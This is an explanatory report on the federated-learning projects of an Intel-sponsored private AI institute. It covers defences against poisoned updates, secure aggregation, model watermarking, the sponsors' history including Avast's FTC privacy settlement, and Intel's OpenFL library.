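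zPROBE lets a server reject poisoned updates that it cannot see. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement about a hidden number is true without revealing the number. In the main tests the server put 50 clients into seven random groups and used secure aggregation to learn each group's average. From the median of these averages and their spread, it calculated an acceptable range for every parameter. Each client then had to prove that its update was within the range. Clients commit to their updates before the server announces the range, so a cheat cannot adjust its numbers to fit.

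Checking every parameter would take too long, so the server picks a few at random. If an attacker has changed 30% of the parameters, 15 checks will find at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.7¹⁵ = 99.5%

An attacker who changes fewer parameters is harder to catch. At 10% the server needs 51 checks.

When a quarter of the clients were malicious, attacks on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 45% to 90% without a defence and by 3% to 7% with zPROBE. A client's computing time per round doubled from 0.23 to 0.46 seconds. zPROBE gives up some privacy, because the server sees the averages of groups of about seven clients as well as the overall total. Ghodsi and colleagues tried a known attack on such averages, and it could not produce recognisable images from groups of more than four clients.

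### Southern California's joint training

Avestimehr and Annavaram planned a system in which several data owners would train a model together, using trusted execution environments to make the training safer and faster. Two 2021 papers from Avestimehr's group fit parts of this plan, but it is unconfirmed whether the institute supported them.

*LightSecAgg* (So, He and colleagues, 2021) deals with clients that disconnect partway through a round, as phones often do. The remaining masks then no longer cancel out. In the earlier example, hospitals A, B and C hid the values 80, 120 and 300 by adding 70, −20 and −50. If A disconnects, the server receives 100 and 250, which add up to 350 instead of B and C's true total of 420. Older protocols correct the total by reconstructing the missing client's masks, which becomes slow when many clients drop out.

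LightSecAgg gives each hospital a mask of its own, and the server recovers only the sum of the masks. Suppose B's mask is 40 and C's is 10, so they upload 160 and 310. Each has also picked a second random number, 5 for B and 7 for C. For each mask z and its second number n, B holds the piece 2z + n and C holds z + n:

- B has 85 from its own mask and 27 from C's, and sends the server the total, 112.
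- C has 45 from B's mask and 17 from its own, and sends the total, 62.

The difference, 112 − 62 = 50, is the sum of the two masks. The server subtracts it from 470 and gets 420, the correct total for B and C, without learning either mask.

In a test with 200 clients, half of which dropped out after uploading, a round took 300 seconds with LightSecAgg, compared with 608 and 2,216 seconds with the two older protocols. The advantage was smaller for the largest model because training took most of the time. LightSecAgg assumes that all participants follow the protocol, and So and colleagues leave protection against malicious clients to later work.

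The second paper, *3LegRace* (Niu, Ali and Avestimehr, 2021), uses trusted execution environments. These are slow for training because they cannot use GPUs, which are fast but unprotected. *3LegRace* splits the data between the two. At each of the network's main layers, the trusted environment keeps the dominant patterns in the data, which take up little space. The GPU receives the remainder, with a little random noise added, and does most of the computation. The layer's calculation is linear, so the results for the two parts add up to the result for the whole, apart from the effect of the noise.

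Training was up to 7.6 times faster than in the protected area alone. But the method is for one data owner who rents a computer, so it would be only a component of the joint training the project promised. Niu and colleagues also exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical signals such as a processor's power consumption.

### Toronto's questions and Waterloo's watermarks

Papernot's project in Toronto would let participants use each other's models without combining them. A hospital could encrypt a difficult scan and send it to other hospitals, whose models would classify it without anyone there seeing it. Noise added to the answers would prevent the first hospital from learning about the others' patients.

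For example, suppose ten hospitals vote and the result is eight to two for "benign". Changing one patient's record can change at most one hospital's vote. Noise of about one or two votes hides such a change and will rarely reverse the result. If only three hospitals vote and the result is two to one, the same noise will often reverse it. This is a difficulty for the project, which Intel's summary describes as meant for a small number of participants.

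*CaPC Learning* (2021), by Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues, has almost the same aim as the project. It thanks Intel as a sponsor but does not mention the institute. It also cites Intel encryption software accessed in September 2020, so the work had begun before the sponsors announced the awards. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023), which thanks the same group, also credits Intel but not the institute.

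Asokan's project in Waterloo aimed to protect the model as well as the data. Any client could copy the shared model and sell it, and a watermark helps the owner prove the theft. The owner trains the model to give odd answers to a secret set of inputs, such as 100 images with random labels from ten classes. An unrelated model would match about ten of the labels by chance, while a copy would match nearly all.

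Such a watermark is technically a backdoor that the owner planted. Defences that remove backdoors, like FLAME's noise, might therefore remove watermarks too, which would make the Waterloo and TRUFFLE projects hard to combine.

The Waterloo group also planned ways to combine updates while leaking less information, and looked into processor designs that resist side-channel attacks, a danger that neither 3LegRace nor CrowdGuard covers. WAFFLE, a 2020 paper that Asokan co-wrote, presents a watermarking method for federated learning, but no link between it and the institute has been confirmed.

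### Cryptography, hardware or noise

The approaches differ in what they cost and in whom the user has to trust:

| Approach | Main cost | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| ScionFL | Heavy traffic between servers | At least one server keeps its pieces secret, and all follow the protocol |
| zPROBE | Twice the computing time for clients | The server follows the protocol |
| LightSecAgg | Extra messages between clients | Everyone follows the protocol, and not too many collude |
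| 3LegRace | Slower training than on a GPU alone | The chip maker, and the small amount of noise |
| Toronto's plan | Less accurate answers | The noise is strong enough, and someone really adds it |

The researchers disagree about whether several servers are better than one. Ghodsi and colleagues object that it can be hard in practice to find servers that will not collude. Ben-Itzhak and colleagues argue that a single server has too much power, since it chooses the clients and controls everything they receive. They add that with several servers, data stays private even if the authorities demand access to all but one. Both criticisms are valid. Several servers seem the better choice for hospitals, because rival institutions could each run one, but an app company would have to find an outside partner with no interest in sharing data with it.

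Cryptography and protected hardware hide the calculation but not the finished model, which can reveal training data. Differential privacy uses noise to limit what the model reveals, so Ben-Itzhak and colleagues suggest adding it to ScionFL, though this would reduce accuracy further.

Hardware suited Intel best, and four of the five plans involved it. Darmstadt and Southern California wanted to use trusted execution environments such as Intel's SGX, San Diego's accelerators were to complement Intel's processors, and Waterloo was to study safer chips. Toronto's plan relied only on cryptography and noise. But the methods in ScionFL and zPROBE, the two papers that credit an Intel institute, don't require special Intel hardware. Ghodsi and colleagues ran the zPROBE experiments on a desktop computer with a processor from AMD, Intel's main rival.

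## What became of the institute and its sponsors

By October 2022, VMware had replaced Borsetta as the institute's third sponsor, according to the first version of the ScionFL paper by Ben-Itzhak and colleagues. VMware is an American company that sells businesses software for running data centres and cloud services. Three of the ten ScionFL team members worked there, so the team should have known who was paying. TU Darmstadt's *New Private AI Collaborative Research Institute* (2021), a notice from March, mentions Borsetta and not VMware, so the change probably came later.

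Intel's website gives two versions of the institute's founding. *Responsible AI Research*, as of April 2026, describes the institute as "established by Intel, Avast and VMWare". *The Future of Security and Privacy*, as of January 2026, describes it as "launched in collaboration with" Avast and Borsetta. The security page is right about the launch, because the December 2020 announcements name Borsetta. The responsible-AI page most likely presents a later list of sponsors as the founders.

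We found no announcement of VMware joining, and neither Intel page explains what happened to Borsetta. Borsetta may have withdrawn or promised money for only a year or two.

VMware's interest is easier to understand, because it sells software for organisations that rent computing from several cloud providers at once. ScionFL needs several servers that do not collude, and Ben-Itzhak and colleagues write that this suits such organisations.

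### Whether the institute still exists

The sponsors seem to have planned more than one round of awards. In the launch announcement, Intel called the nine projects the "first" and their leaders the "2021 inaugural university awardees". Searches have found no second call for proposals, so the original nine are the only known awards.

The best record of later activity is the University of Würzburg's project page, where the list of publications ends in 2024. The 2024 entry, CrowdGuard, was first released in 2022 under another title, so the most recent new work on the list dates from 2023. That would fit awards of about three years, but it's also possible that nobody updates the page any more. The list is also a loose record, since it includes a master's thesis on software flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) from October 2020, two months before the sponsors announced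 the awards.

Other pages describe the institute as if it were still running. In January 2026, TU Darmstadt's *Research Centers* page described the institute's mission in the present tense and linked to its website, private-ai.org. None of these Intel and university pages mentions a closure. But universities often leave such pages up for years after a project ends, so it is unknown whether the institute still pays anyone.

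Two of the sponsors have new owners. Avast merged in 2022 into the company now called Gen Digital, and Broadcom bought VMware in 2023. Intel now refers to its partner as "VMware by Broadcom". There is no evidence that either new owner cut spending on the institute, although new owners often cut spending on outside research.

### The Avast privacy case

In 2024 Avast settled a case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over the sale of its customers' browsing histories. Avast had bought a rival antivirus maker, Jumpshot, and turned it into an analytics company. The FTC alleged that from 2014 to 2020 Jumpshot sold data collected by Avast's antivirus software and browser extensions to more than 100 buyers, including advertisers and data brokers. During that time, Avast was telling customers that its products would block tracking.

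Avast had said that an algorithm removed identifying details from the data before it reached Jumpshot's clients. The FTC alleged that the algorithm left in enough detail for clients to trace some browsing histories back to particular people or devices.

Avast shut down Jumpshot in January 2020, according to *Information Regarding Avast's Settlement with the FTC*, a notice from its AVG brand. Avast announced the institute eleven months later. The FTC announced the settlement on 22 February 2024, according to the law firm Hunton, and the final order followed on 26 June. Three commissioners voted for the order and two did not take part.

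The FTC's order required Avast to pay $16.5 million and banned it from selling browsing data for advertising. Avast also had to delete the data it had passed to Jumpshot, along with any products or algorithms derived from it, and set up a privacy programme. In a statement to AARP, the American association for older people, Avast said it disagreed with the FTC's allegations and account of the facts but was "pleased to resolve this matter".

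PPC Land reported that the FTC began sending refunds on 2 December 2025. The FTC put the total at nearly $15.3 million for 103,152 customers, an average of about $148 each. In June 2026, Gen Digital's deputy general counsel certified that the privacy programme was in place (Li, 2026).

The case weakens Avast's standing as a sponsor of privacy research. Intel argued when it announced the institute that privacy concerns keep data on home computers, yet until January 2020 Avast had been uploading browsing histories from such computers to sell. Avast may have sponsored the institute to repair its reputation, or to learn from customers' data without holding it, but Avast gave neither reason in its announcements.

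The case has little bearing on the research, because whether the calculations in ScionFL or FLAME are correct does not depend on who paid for them. The FTC's statements about the case do not mention the institute, and there is no evidence that any of the nine projects used Jumpshot's data.

Avast's collection of browsing histories illustrates a limit of federated learning. The method limits what the server needs to receive, but the company that writes the client software can still make it send other data. Even if Avast had trained its malware detectors by federated learning with the best secure aggregation available, its programs on customers' computers could have kept uploading browsing histories.

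### OpenFL and EDEN

The sponsors' work on federated learning reached users mainly through OpenFL, a free software library that Intel had developed itself. In 2023 Intel moved OpenFL to the LF AI & Data Foundation, the Linux Foundation's group for AI software, so that other companies could contribute through a neutral host. TFiR reported that VMware, Penn Medicine and Flower Labs, which makes a competing library, joined Intel in presenting the project to the foundation.

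VMware also contributed a compression method called EDEN. It grew out of an earlier method, DRIVE, which "rotates" an update before rounding it. In simple cases this means replacing the numbers with sums and differences of all of them. Suppose an update consists of the four numbers 8, 2, 0 and 0, and the client compresses it to one bit per number, as in ScionFL. The 2 then has to become either 0 or 8. The client can instead send half of each of these:

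- 8 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 10, which gives 5
- 8 − 2 + 0 − 0 = 6, which gives 3
- 8 + 2 − 0 − 0 = 10, which gives 5
- 8 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 6, which gives 3

Now there are only two different values, so one bit per number represents them exactly. The server gets back 8, 2, 0 and 0 by repeating the same calculation on 5, 3, 5 and 3. Real updates don't reduce to two values like this, but Ben-Itzhak and colleagues explain that rotation usually brings the smallest and largest values closer together, which makes the rounding error smaller.

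VMware reported an experiment in which ten participants trained an image network, ResNet18, on the CIFAR-100 photographs. EDEN compressed their updates to 0.5 bits per parameter, a 64th of the usual 32, and accuracy was competitive with training on uncompressed updates. (An average below one bit is possible if, for example, the client leaves some parameters out.) None of the other compression methods in the test worked at that size. At this rate, the 40-megabyte update of a ten-million-parameter model would shrink to about 0.6 megabytes, and the total for the car that takes part in a hundred rounds would fall from 4 gigabytes to about 63 megabytes.

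Intel called EDEN a "very important contribution" to version 1.5 of OpenFL. The same release let developers add differential privacy and watermarks to federated training. The Toronto and Waterloo projects also covered these techniques, but no link between the projects and the new features has been confirmed.

EDEN probably should not be counted as a result of the institute. Ben-Itzhak and Vargaftik of VMware worked on both EDEN and ScionFL, but VMware's announcement credits "the Intel-VMware collaboration" and does not mention the institute. EDEN's other designers came from University College London, Ben-Gurion University, Stanford and Harvard, none of which had an award. This is a guess, but VMware's sponsorship and its work on OpenFL may well have been parts of one agreement with Intel.

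### What organisations needed

The institute was founded on the premise that organisations had useful data they could not pool, and that federated learning was not yet private and secure enough to solve the problem. Intel's brain tumour study with Penn Medicine, which involved 71 institutions, supports at least the first half of that premise. *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (2025) describes a competition, also run on OpenFL, to find efficient and robust ways to combine updates from models that outline brain tumours in scans. This is close to the institute's own subject, but the acknowledged funding came from the US National Institutes of Health and, for computing, from Lilly Endowment. Four Intel employees co-wrote the paper and disclosed that Intel could profit from greater demand for such computing.

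The second half of the premise looks incomplete. In a later post about its products, Intel wrote that OpenFL was excellent for research but that business customers "require an easy-to-use turnkey solution" that is simple to install, manage and expand. Intel had a reason to stress the difference, since it was advertising such a product, Intel Tiber Secure Federated AI, but the point is still plausible. Before three hospitals can train a model together, they have to record their patients' data in the same way, install compatible software and agree on who fixes it when it breaks. None of the nine project summaries is about that kind of work.

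In the same post, Intel claims that insurers, drug companies and health care providers use OpenFL widely, but gives no user numbers. It also claims that OpenFL is the only federated learning software approved for the International Space Station. Intel advertises the paid product partly on security and on keeping data in its owner's custody, so the institute's concerns still mattered to customers, as one requirement among several.

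How to move federated training from trials to routine use was still under discussion in September 2026, when *From Pilots to Production* (2026) set out lessons from its use across scientific institutions. The paper cites three alternatives to Intel's OpenFL: Flower, NVIDIA's FLARE and APPFL. It also cites work from 2026 on differential privacy and on watermarks for federated models, so researchers were evidently still working on both problems more than five years after the institute funded projects on them.

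### How much credit the institute can take

The institute provided only part of the funding even for the papers that name it. ScionFL's acknowledgements list the European Research Council first, then two German Research Foundation programmes and the institute as co-funders, without giving the amount from each. The paper appeared 22 months after the institute's launch, so the award could have supported the work from the start.

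FLAME is probably the best-known paper that credits the institute, but it is one of the weakest examples of what the institute made possible. Its first version appeared in January 2021, about a month after the sponsors announced the awards. A paper of that scope takes much longer than a month, so the team must have done most of the work before the institute's money could have arrived. The award may have paid for later revisions, but FLAME also lists many other funders.

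CrowdGuard is a better example. It first appeared in October 2022, credits the institute, and relies on trusted execution environments, as promised for TRUFFLE. But the Darmstadt group had worked with Intel for years before the award and might have found the money elsewhere.

The Toronto papers thank Intel but not the institute, although the timing of at least one fits. *CaPC Learning* also thanks Microsoft, and *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* also thanks Amazon, Apple and Meta, but neither thanks Avast. This suggests that Intel supported Papernot's group separately from the institute, unless the institute's sponsors divided its projects among themselves and Intel was the only one of them that paid for Toronto's.
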